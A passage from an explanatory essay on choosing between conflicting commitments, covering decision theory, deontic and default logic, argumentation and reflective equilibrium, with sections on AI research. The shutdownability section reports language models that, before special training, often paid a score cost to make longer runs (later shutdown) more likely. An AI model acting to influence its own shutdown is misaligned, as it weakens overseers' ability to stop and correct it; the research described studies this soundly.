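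The opponents may also say that only final outcomes matter. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but think this means an agent should care about the considerations that favour those outcomes, not only about which outcome it prefers overall. In the student's case, an even chance of A+ or B+ is worth 5.5 by each commitment, and an even chance of A or B is worth 5, whichever outcome goes with heads.

They use the same idea against Negative Dominance, the principle that would let an agent keep C rather than take the even lottery. Suppose someone can choose between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. She may reasonably prefer the certain package because it beats that average in both respects, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the gamble's outcomes alone. If this is right,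 the student may likewise prefer the lottery to C.

Their main argument begins with outcomes that an agent can rank. D is again arrest at the border, which has no value under either commitment. The student should not care whether a coin gives him A on heads and D on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for B and D. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
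|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | B | A |
| 3 | B | D | A |
| 4 | B | A | D |

Swapping D with A or with B turns each gamble into the next. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent ignores states in which two gambles have the same outcome, so the student is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, he is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same outcome in state 3, so he must also be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, or B in state 1 and A in state 2. Therefore, he doesn't care which side of a coin means leaving, and he prefers any arrangement that improves both outcomes.

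Doody's button example requires an outcome in which the chooser gets both holidays, but the student can't be in England and at home at once. Francis and Gustafsson's argument suits his case better because it needs only something worse than both options. An opponent can still reject the sure-thing principle, as some decision theorists do for other reasons. Rejecting the premise about A and D would be more drastic, because it would rule out reasoning from probabilities almost everywhere.

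### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train artificial agents to choose at random between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no preference between the two. By their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This behavioural definition doesn't distinguish an unranked pair from a tie, so one would still need the small-improvement test to tell them apart.

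Their agents collect coins on a small grid. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series and can't tell one run from another. In run *i*, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

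where λ is 0.9, *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. After two short runs, the first factor is 0.9 for another short run and 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't deliberately alternate, because it doesn't remember its earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and always take the best coin for that length.

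They score agents on two measures. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the lengths it chooses, −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*), which is different from the neutrality of a rule. With two lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses them equally often.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks. It trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids not used in training. A later version of the paper also reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which chose among written options for new kinds of task. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary training or, for the language models, for the model before the new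 training.

| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.936 → 0.900 | 0.199 → 0.995 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.667 → 0.742 | 0.000 → 0.747 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.635 → 0.742 | 0.000 → 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.009 → 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.944 → 1.000 | 0.709 → 0.999 |

Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice made the neural networks more useful by preventing them from fitting the training grids too closely.

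The usefulness score is designed not to count the coins an agent forgoes by pressing the button only half the time. In the main example, such an agent collects coins worth 2.5 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 3. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably. Thornley and colleagues found that the new method takes little extra training. They also expect real-world agents to pursue goals effectively while treating the chances of shutdown as fixed, but these experiments don't test that.

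The designers, not the agents, set the odds here. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. When Thornley and colleagues did not divide by *m* and varied one coin's value while the other stayed at 1, the entropy remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. That is a fairly loose standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.5.

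Whether such an agent would accept shutdown depends on the further claim that an agent choosing at random between lengths won't give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that does so with a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then spends money to bias it, when she could have chosen the side she wanted.

The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tested this claim with 500 prompts. In each, the language model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This still raised its expected score, because longer runs scored higher. Training roughly halved the average probability of this choice. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, this was the most likely choice on 59 per cent of prompts for Qwen and 53 per cent for Llama. Afterwards, the figure was less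 than 1 per cent for both. The models had trained only on choices without uncertainty, so this is evidence that the training generalises. But the theory predicts that the agent will never make this choice, and a model that acts on probabilities of 0.30 or 0.23 will make it fairly often. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general.

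### Predicting one's own choice

A reflective agent may also need to randomise in order to predict its own choice correctly. Suppose that whenever the student predicts he will leave, he thinks of his mother and stays, and whenever he predicts he will stay, he thinks of the fight and leaves. Any definite prediction he makes is then false. If he predicts that he will leave with probability ½ and lets a coin decide, his prediction is correct.

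Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made this idea precise in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than *q*, even if the program consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *q*, it may answer at random.

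A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than ½, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always returns 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always returns 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once.

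These odds come from consistency rather than equal treatment. If the program queries the oracle about a probability of 0.7 instead, it must return 1 with probability 0.7. If an agent uses the oracle to compare two options of exactly equal value, consistency allows any odds, so the agent's choice can depend on which oracle it uses.

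## Conflicting rules, permitted violations and halting

Many commitments are rules that an agent either follows or breaks, so the agent has no scores to add up or bargain over. Suppose one of the student's rules requires him to leave for England (A) and another requires him to stay with his mother (B). He can't do both, and none of his other commitments ranks one rule above the other.

### Two acceptable sets of conclusions

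The student's position is hard to describe in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation. In the standard system, an agent that ought to do X and ought to do Y ought to do both. The system also holds that no agent ought to do the impossible, so the student's two rules produce a contradiction. Allowing impossible duties makes matters worse, because an agent also ought to do whatever follows from its duties, and everything follows from a contradiction. The student would then have a duty to do anything at all, including betraying his brother's comrades.

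In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave up the step that combines two duties into a duty to do both. On his account, an agent ought to do X if some outcome with X satisfies a set of rules that no outcome without X fully satisfies. Leaving satisfies the first rule and staying does not, so the student ought to leave. By the same reasoning, he ought to stay. But he has no duty to do both, because no outcome includes both.

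John Horty showed in 1994 that *default logic*, which Raymond Reiter had published in 1980, gives the same results. A default in this logic is a rule that permits a conclusion unless that conclusion contradicts something the reasoner already accepts. The student starts from the fact that he can't do both A and B, and has the defaults "conclude A" and "conclude B".

1. If he applies the first default, he accepts A. Together with the fact, A implies that he won't do B, so the second default no longer applies.
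2. If he applies the second default first, he accepts B and can no longer apply the first.

Each route ends in what Reiter called an *extension*, a consistent set of conclusions to which no further default applies. A *credulous* reasoner adopts one of the two extensions, though nothing in the logic favours either. If it applies its defaults in the order they are listed, the result is arbitrary. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what both extensions contain. It accepts neither A nor B, but it does accept "A or B", which follows from each.

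These attitudes lead to different views of whether the student does wrong. If he has every duty that some extension supports, as van Fraassen thought, he violates a duty whatever he does, and may owe his mother an apology for leaving. If his only duty is to do A or B, he violates no duty by leaving.

Default logic still combines duties when they are consistent. In Horty's example, a man ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and he also ought not to fight. He plainly ought to do alternative service. A logic that never combined duties could not derive this, but default logic can because it puts both rules into one extension.

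Horty later warned against trusting a conclusion that each extension supports for a different reason. If one informant tells you that you will inherit from your father and not your mother, and another tells you the reverse, both reports imply that you will inherit, but you have reason to doubt both because they contradict each other. The warning seems to apply less to the student, who doesn't suspect that either rule is a mistake. His duty to do A or B at least excludes getting himself arrested at the border. It also excludes any compromise that serves each commitment only in part, because partial compliance with a rule of this kind counts for nothing.

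### Dropping as few values as possible

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to robots. Each value is a formula that a plan makes true or false, and a moral conflict occurs when no plan makes them all true. The robot can then temporarily set values aside until some plan satisfies the rest. Every plan satisfies some set of values, even if that set is empty, so the robot also needs a standard for which losses are acceptable. One standard accepts a set if no larger satisfiable set includes it, and the other accepts a set if no satisfiable set has more members.

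Both standards permit the robot to drop either rule when "do not kill humans" conflicts with "do not leave the door open". Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into priority levels. Like Levi with his reserve criteria, they want lower levels to break ties that the higher levels leave unresolved.

This works for the robot, because killing and doors belong on different levels. It works less well for the student, whose two commitments share the top level. Suppose he puts his own safety on the level below. Under the first standard, he compares the sets of values that each plan satisfies. Each plan satisfies a different commitment, so neither set includes the other. The formal definition lets him look at the lower level only if the two top-level sets are identical, so he never gets to consider safety. Under the second standard, he counts the top-level values each plan satisfies. Each satisfies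 one, so he chooses the safer plan. But the count, like the weights in a bargain, depends on how he divides his values. If he listed his mother's company and her health separately, he would choose to stay before considering safety.

### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a model that records only which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is *admissible* if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A more cautious reasoner uses the *grounded extension*. To build it, the reasoner starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and repeats until there are no more to add.

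The student has an argument for leaving, because France needs him, and an argument for staying, because his mother needs him. The two arguments attack each other, and each alone forms a preferred extension, so a credulous reasoner may accept either. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments have an attacker. A sceptical reasoner can conclude even less than in default logic, since the framework contains no argument for "A or B".

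The student's earlier Condorcet cycle leaves even a credulous reasoner with no argument to accept. Suppose the argument for leaving attacks the argument for the resistance cell, the argument for the cell attacks the argument for staying, and the argument for staying attacks the argument for leaving. Each argument can then be defended only by the argument it attacks, so the only admissible set is the empty one.

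In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon added values to Dung's model, so that an attack fails if the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacker. If the student ranks the fight above his mother, only the argument for leaving survives, and if he ranks his mother higher, only the argument for staying does. Without a ranking, both attacks succeed and there are again two preferred extensions. The model can therefore determine which arguments survive under a given ranking, but not which ranking to use.

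However, some conclusions hold under every ordering. In Bench-Capon's example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from Carla's house. An argument from the value of life supports taking it, and an argument from property attacks that one. A third argument, also from property, attacks the second on the grounds that Hal can compensate Carla. If life outranks property, the first argument survives because the second's attack on it fails. The first also survives if property outranks life, because the third argument defeats the second.

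The student could look for an argument of this kind. If an aunt could care for his mother as well as he does, concern for his mother would itself defeat the argument for staying, and he could leave regardless of which value he ranked higher. This would end the deadlock without a ranking, but only by showing that the two rules conflicted less than he thought.

### Agents that must authorise their violations

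The Axionic Agency Lab has built small software agents that must act when their commitments conflict. The group, announced in December 2025, studies the conditions under which a self-modifying system remains an agent (*Axionic Agency Lab*, 2025). The project is small, and its papers on these tests name two authors, David McFadzean and the language model ChatGPT 5.2. The figures below come from study notes on the papers rather than the papers themselves. *Axionic Agency Research* describes the notes as the understanding of an AI studying the framework, and *Axionic Papers*, their index, calls them working notes and says the initial study of 68 papers took about three days. Nothing in the notes indicates peer review or independent replication, so the results deserve less confidence than those of the shutdown experiments.

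McFadzean (2026), in *VIII.3 — Coherence Under Self-Conflict*, tested an agent that goes through the same steps before every action.

1. The agent writes a justification in a fixed format.
2. A compiler turns the justification into constraints by fixed rules, without guessing at its meaning or repairing errors.
3. The constraints remove forbidden actions from the feasible ones.
4. A selector picks one of the remaining actions without access to the agent's beliefs, preferences or justification.
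5. The program carries out the action.

If the justification doesn't compile, or if no action remains, the agent halts.

At each step the program also receives a map of which commitments each action would violate and which it would preserve. On 60 per cent of steps, every action violates something. On the other 40 per cent, at least one action violates nothing. The agent may break a commitment only if its justification authorises the violation, and the compiler accepts an authorisation only under these conditions:

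- The conflict that the justification describes matches the map.
- No available action would avoid all violations.
- The authorisation doesn't reverse a priority that the agent set at an earlier step.

McFadzean compared the full agent with two damaged versions and a baseline that can act without justification, and ran each condition with five random seeds.

| Condition | Violation rate | Halt rate |
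|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.4% | 0% |
| Full agent | 60.0% | 0% |
| Scrambled justifications | 0% | 100% |
| Compiler bypassed | 72.0% | 0% |

Since 60 per cent of steps force a violation, the full agent did as well as any agent that keeps acting can. The baseline and the bypassed agent also broke commitments on roughly 30 per cent of the steps where they could have avoided it. The agent with scrambled justifications broke no commitments only because it halted before it could break any.

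These results show that the compiler enforced its conditions, but they are little evidence of judgment. The map already listed what each action violated, so a short program that looked up the action with the fewest violations would also reach 60 per cent. The violation rate is the same whichever commitment the agent breaks, so it can't show whether the agent had any basis for its choice.

A second version required each justification to predict which actions it would forbid and allow, and which violations and preservations would then be inevitable. A wrong prediction halted the agent. A hand-written generator of justifications made no errors and again produced 60 violations in 100 steps. When a language model wrote the justifications, the agent completed none of five episodes in the first two runs, one in the third and four in the fourth. Its median survival rose from 3 steps to 20. If the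 developers adjusted the instructions between runs, those changes account for some of the improvement.

In *VIII.7 — Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)*, McFadzean (2026) then asked what an agent needs to notice a conflict. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid, collecting and delivering items under rules that sometimes contradicted each other. With access to the rules' conditions and effects, it succeeded in all 100 trials. When meaningless tokens replaced the conditions and effects, the agent still received the rules' names, types and priorities and a record of which ones had conflicted. It succeeded in none of those 100 trials and never recognised a contradiction, although it made no errors in carrying out actions.

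The architecture makes success depend on that recognition, so the total failure is partly a result of the design. It is still plausible that an agent has to understand what its rules require to treat deadlocks differently from ordinary conflicts. A log of collisions records that two rules conflicted, but not whether another action would have satisfied both.

### Whether an earlier priority justifies itself

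The condition against reversing priorities makes the first collision between two rules very important, because the agent has to keep to the same side afterwards. Suppose the agent first meets the student's conflict, and nothing it holds ranks the fight above his mother. The compiler will accept a truthful justification for breaking either rule. If the agent protects the fight because that rule came first in a list, the order of the list will decide every later collision between the two, and the agent will break the rule protecting his mother each time.

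The condition is useful because an agent that could change its priorities at every step could justify whatever it already wanted to do. A fixed priority prevents this, but the opposite priority, if also fixed, would prevent it just as well. Consistency can justify keeping a policy but not choosing it in the first place, because an agent that had begun by protecting the mother could cite its own record in the same way.

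The condition also rules out the fairer policy of tossing a coin once to decide which commitment wins first, then alternating between them. That policy is predictable and treats both commitments alike, but it reverses their priority at every conflict. A better safeguard against opportunism would restrict changes to the policy instead of changes in which commitment wins.

### Deadlock as a legitimate outcome

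The lab's next design, described in notes and a summary from February 2026, drops authorised violations. *Governance Without Gods* (2026) compares the central program, the *kernel*, to a computer processor, which executes instructions without understanding their purpose. The kernel keeps a list of *authorities*, which are permissions to change something within a given scope. It may not rank, merge or interpret them. *XI.1* (2026) extends the scheme to values by treating each value commitment as a separate authority.

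*X.3* (2026) describes a test with two authorities of the same scope, status and duration, neither of which permitted any change. The program received four requests for actions on which the authorities conflicted and two requests from a third party with no authority. It refused the first four because of the conflict and the other two because it found no authority behind them. After establishing that no action was possible, it entered a deadlock state and stayed there. Both authorities remained in force throughout.

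In the next test, one authority permitted a contested action and the other did not. The program refused the action and entered deadlock. *X.4* (2026) lists what happened under three continuations:

| Instruction from outside | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroy the authority that lacks the permission | The action goes ahead and the deadlock ends |
| Destroy both authorities | The program refuses every action for lack of authority |
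| No instruction | The deadlock continues indefinitely |

The lab concluded that a conflict can end without anyone hiding responsibility for the result, but that ending it is "necessarily destructive". The test supports the first claim better than the second. Its design counted ranking, merging and narrowing authorities as failures, so destruction was the only permitted way to end a conflict. The test therefore can't show that an agent free to use another method would have to destroy a commitment.

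Destroying an authority doesn't resolve the student's deadlock either. Someone has to choose which authority to destroy, and if the student chooses, he again has one commitment in favour of each answer. The kernel is neutral because somebody else makes the decision. This has an advantage, since a record of who destroyed which authority identifies the person responsible and makes it hard to present the choice as a technical necessity. However, the record doesn't give that person a reason to choose one authority over the other.

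According to *X.1 — Governance Without Semantics*, the kernel also detects a conflict only when two authorities contend for the same part of the system. It doesn't detect a conflict between two commitments that disagree about what matters but never compete for the same part.

The notes contain no results on coordination. *XI.1*, dated 5 February 2026, lists six planned stages and marks only the first, on software tools, as complete. The lab did not yet know whether several authorities can coordinate without an arbiter. It expected that agents reflecting under these restrictions would often fail, either by refusing to act or by repeatedly changing their commitments. *X.8* (2026) also leaves open whether deadlock is desirable.

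### What halting costs

Halting is arguably the even-handed response. Suppose the student can leave, stay or halt, and both commitments rank halting last. A decisive rule that is anonymous and neutral must then choose halting, for the same reason it had to choose arrest in the earlier border case. This favours neither commitment, but it satisfies both less well than leaving or staying would.

In the lab's tests, a halt had no further consequences because the test world stopped when the program did. Outside a test, events continue after the agent halts. A student who refuses to decide stays at home with his mother, so halting has the same result as B. Like the veto rule, halting keeps the agent's current state, which may favour one side.

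Halting is most useful when the agent can safely wait and someone better placed can decide, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. The driver who can stop before reaching the tree can wait safely, unlike the driver on the railway track. An agent with a policy of halting therefore has to judge whether halting is safe, and its commitments may conflict on that question too.

### Language models with conflicting principles

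Developers often train language models with written principles and with human judgments of which of two answers is better. The principles can conflict, and someone or something then has to decide which one prevails. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often such conflicts occur in two collections of paired answers, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project whose researchers had supplied them as a starting point for a public consultation. For each principle, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer complied better, or whether neither did.

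A pair shows *consensus* if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, *conflict* if principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either. Conflicts made up 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. For those pairs, Buyl and colleagues counted how often an annotator, human or machine, sided with each principle against each of the others. From these counts they fitted a weight to each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. If one principle's weight exceeds another's by *d*, the model predicts that the annotator will side with the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), which is 50 per cent for equal weights and 73 per cent for a difference of 1.

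In the table, the first figure in each pair is for HH-RLHF and the second is for PKU-SafeRLHF. The last column gives the share of principle pairs that the annotator ranked in the opposite order to the human annotators.

| Annotator | Choices against a consensus | Principles ranked differently from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9%, 14.4% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8%, 13.6% | 14.3%, 15.9% |
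| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 67.3%, 50.3% | 71.2%, 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6%, 7.7% | 52.8%, 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3%, 6.9% | 36.6%, 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7%, 0.9% | 35.1%, 25.1% |

Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then use its predictions to train a language model. The reward models ranked the principles much as people did, but Llama, which had been trained this way, did not. GPT-4o's low figures in the first column mean little, because GPT-4o also judged what each principle favoured. All the language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers don't describe current systems.

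Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus of the principles. That is closer to a failure of efficiency than to arbitrary tie-breaking. By their definition, a choice made in a deadlock can never be arbitrary, because there is no consensus to go against. Their fitted weights don't identify deadlocks either. If two principles each prevail half the time, they might be tied or unranked, or the annotator might have good reasons for favoring different principles in different contexts. A direct test of label-dependence would check whether a model's choice changes when the same two answers are swapped, and then when the principles are reordered.

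In another 2025 experiment, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote requests that set two legitimate values against each other and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' responses diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests. Disagreement on this scale suggests that the companies' written principles leave many conflicts open, but each model could still have a stable ranking of values that differs from the others'.

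Training may settle some conflicts by chance. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of its constitutional method, in which the model draws one principle at random each time it revises an answer or compares two. This resembles the student's lottery of drawing a commitment at random and following it. Here too, the odds depend on how the options are divided up, because an idea that the developers write as two principles is drawn twice as often. Unlike the student, who draws when he has to act, the model draws during training, and the finished model may respond to the same conflict in the same way every time.

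Buyl and colleagues let the language models prefer neither answer, the nearest equivalent to halting in their experiment. They calculated their measures only from cases where a model chose an answer, so the figures don't show whether the models abstained more often when principles conflicted.

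## Revising the commitments

A student who tosses a coin, keeps a default or halts leaves his commitments unchanged. He could instead revise them until they no longer conflict. Wang reserves the word *resolution* for this. An agent resolves a hard choice when it starts with no preference between the options and forms one through deliberation, without learning anything new about them. A coin toss selects an option without giving the student a preference, so he would have as much reason to toss again if he faced the same choice the next day.

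People seem to want more than a way to pick an option. *Incommensurability and Agency* gives the example of house hunters who conclude that a small place near work, a bigger one further out and one in need of repair are incommensurate. Most of them keep deliberating instead of rolling a die. They may be working out what to care about more, but they may also suspect that they have missed a fact.

### Creating a reason by an act of will

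Ruth Chang has developed the best-known account of how deliberation could create a preference in such a case. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) begins with personal relationships. If you are casually dating Harry and he needs a kidney, his need may give you no special reason to offer yours, but it may once you have committed yourself to him. Chang argues that beliefs, desires and intentions can't explain this change. Intending to give Harry a kidney, for example, doesn't by itself give you a reason to do it. On her account, committing yourself is an act of will in which you will Harry's interests to be reasons for you and, under the right conditions, make them reasons by doing so. She compares this with inventing a word. If someone stipulates that "glig" describes philosophy papers that are clear, interesting and insightful, the stipulation gives the word that meaning.

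Chang distinguishes *voluntarist* reasons, which an agent makes in this way, from *given* reasons, which hold whatever the agent wills. Two limits keep agents from creating voluntarist reasons for anything they like.

- An agent can create a voluntarist reason only when its given reasons have run out. This happens when it has neither more, less nor equal reason to take one option, or when one option has more support but it is indeterminate how much more.
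- A voluntarist reason can't reverse what the given reasons favour. A cancer researcher whose vaccine would be lost if she had the operation can will Harry's need to be a reason for it. That narrows the gap, but she still has most reason to keep her kidney.

On this account, the student can will his brother's death to be a further reason for leaving, and he then has most reason to leave. The shopper choosing between identical soup cans can't do the same, because she has equal reason to take either. Chang also thinks the power probably works only between options on a par, not between incomparable ones. Whether the student has it therefore depends on which kind of options he faces, which is disputed.

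### Whether willing is better than tossing a coin

The student could just as well have willed his mother's loneliness to be a further reason for staying. Nothing he already believed or valued favoured one act of will over the other, so his new preference seems as arbitrary as a coin toss.

Chang replies that an agent can have given reasons to use its will instead of a coin. Exercising one's agency may be good in itself, and it gives the agent control over what it has most reason to do. These benefits are real, but the student gets them whichever way he wills. Chang says it is misguided to ask why an agent wills one reason rather than another. Reasons can support willing, but they don't guide its direction, just as nothing guides the choice of a meaning for "glig".

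Even with this answer, the objection still holds under the definition of "arbitrary" used here, because neither the student's commitments nor his evidence supports the direction of his will. The comparison with words makes the problem look larger, because it hardly matters which sound someone picks for a new meaning, but it matters a great deal to the mother which reason her son creates. Chang argues in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that an arbitrary stipulation settles a vague case but leaves something unresolved in a hard one. She must therefore distinguish committing oneself from merely stipulating an answer. The difference seems to be that an agent who commits puts itself behind the result, which makes it answerable for its choice in a way that flipping a coin does not.

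*Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Schaab, 2019) uses one of Chang's own cases to show how much her limits permit. Jane must choose between banking and painting, and her given reasons don't decide between them. She wills that her reason for becoming a banker be the fact that bankers can disappoint poor people who apply for loans. Because both careers are permissible, this reason can settle the choice. A coin toss might also have led Jane to become a banker, but it would not have made that fact her reason.

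Schaab mainly objects that if an agent can cancel a voluntarist reason at will, it is unclear how the agent could ever act against one. When the student turns back at the border, he may have betrayed his decision or simply withdrawn it. Chang accepts that agents can withdraw, and points out that other people may rely on them by then. But the student's unit would rely on him just as much if he had joined it on a coin toss. Schaab proposes that committing oneself means holding oneself accountable, which creates an obligation to oneself. This would explain how the student could fail to live up to his decision, but not why he should have taken on that obligation rather than the opposite one.

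### Making an end more specific

In 1990, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a method that relies more on what the agent already values. He thought that people often deal with conflicting norms by *specifying* them, rather than by deducing an answer from them or weighing them. An agent specifies an end by adding where, when, how, by what means or for whom it will pursue that end. Whatever achieves the more specific end also achieves the original one, so the agent has not simply swapped its end for another.

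The student's wish to avenge his brother is vague in this way. He could do it by fighting in England, hiding fugitives or printing an underground newspaper. If he specifies it as "avenge my brother by working against the occupation where I live", it no longer conflicts with staying. He might defend this by saying that his brother died to protect the family, so a revenge that abandoned their mother would defeat its purpose. He already had this reason, but it had no bearing on his choice while the end remained vague.

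But he could also specify the other end. "Help my mother" might become "see that she has company and enough to live on", and if an aunt could provide both, he could leave. Either specification removes the conflict, but they lead to different acts. A specification can also remove a conflict by leaving out what made it difficult. If his mother needs her son, not just company, the narrower end omits most of what he cared about.

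Richardson judges a specification by whether it makes the agent's norms more coherent, meaning that they fit together and support one another better. He took this idea from *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method for justifying rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. If coherence can select one of the student's two specifications, we must be able to say how an agent measures it.

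### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a procedure that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts, which may be inconsistent in ways that are not obvious. This is a narrower use of the word than in earlier sections. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences, called its principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them.

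Three criteria measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is. Each has the form 1 − *x*², so small departures from the ideal lower the score slightly and large ones lower it much more.

- Account: the theory should imply the commitments and nothing else. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the penalty, and each implication that the agent doesn't accept adds 0.3. Here *x* is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one.
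- Systematicity: a few principles should imply a lot. Here *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- Faithfulness: the agent should keep its initial commitments. Each one that it drops or denies adds 1 to the penalty, and new commitments add nothing. The total is divided as for account.

The overall score is the weighted sum

*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

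where *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

The agent improves its score in alternating steps. It holds its commitments fixed and adopts the theory with the highest *Z*, then holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments with the highest *Z*. It stops when neither step changes anything. If several candidates tie for the highest *Z*, it keeps its current choice if that is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random.

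One of their examples, which uses seven sentences, has the same structure as a deadlock. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. The agent starts out committed to sentences 3 to 7. For the student, sentence 1 might be that one's country comes first, and sentence 2 that one's family does. Sentence 4 might be that he must fight the occupation in person, and sentence 6 that he must not leave a parent alone. The table shows one run of the procedure, with scores calculated from the formulas.

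| Step | What the agent does | *Z* after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adopts sentences 2 and 3 as its principles | 0.970 |
| 2 | accepts everything they imply, and so denies 1 and 4 | 0.987 |
| 3 | drops sentence 3 as a principle | 0.991 |
| 4 | drops sentence 3 as a commitment | 0.992 |

Further steps change nothing. The agent now holds that family comes first and accepts exactly what follows from that, including that he need not fight in person.

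Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure never lowers the score and always stops. It doesn't always find the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs with random initial commitments, it found the best one 95 per cent of the time, and in 75 per cent of those cases the final theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs, with the weights varied at random across their four examples, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. This shows that the procedure is good at maximising *Z*. Whether a high *Z* makes a set of commitments better justified is a separate question, which they answer by appeal to how reasonable the results look.

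### What the weights and the starting point decide

The first step in the example above involved a tie. Sentences 1 and 7 would have made as good a theory as sentences 2 and 3, and the procedure selected one pair at random. If it had selected 1 and 7, the agent would have ended up with the principle that country comes first and would have denied that he must not leave a parent alone.

These two outcomes have the same score for any weights *a*, *s* and *f*, because exchanging sentence 1 with 2, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6 turns each final state into the other without changing the implications or the initial commitments. The same kind of symmetry ruled out a decisive rule for the student's original choice. With the original weights, the model in effect selects one of the two outcomes at random.

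When an agent settles a tie between two views by a random draw, revising its commitments adds beliefs that support the result. At the end, the principle that family comes first supports the judgment about parents, and no remaining commitment conflicts with either. An agent that had forgotten the draw could not tell from its commitments that the opposite view had been equally good. An agent that wants to be honest with itself should keep a record of such draws, or follow both branches to the end before it accepts one. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether an agent should branch at a tie instead of settling it by chance.

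The weights affect how much the agent gives up. With the original weights, keeping all five initial commitments as separate principles and accepting what they imply scores only 0.82, because five principles are unsystematic. This option scores higher than either final state if *f* is more than four times *s*. If *a* is more than about seven times *s*, the procedure adopts these five principles at its first step, without a draw, and keeps them. Some weights therefore let the agent avoid the draw, but only by keeping its unsystematic commitments, and the student would still be deadlocked.

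Beisbart and colleagues consider choosing the weights that make the model's results most plausible, letting the weights vary with the topic, or leaving them to the agent. They admit that the method may "seem quite arbitrary" if the agent is free to choose. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs because the results depended so much on the weights and the size of the sentence pool.

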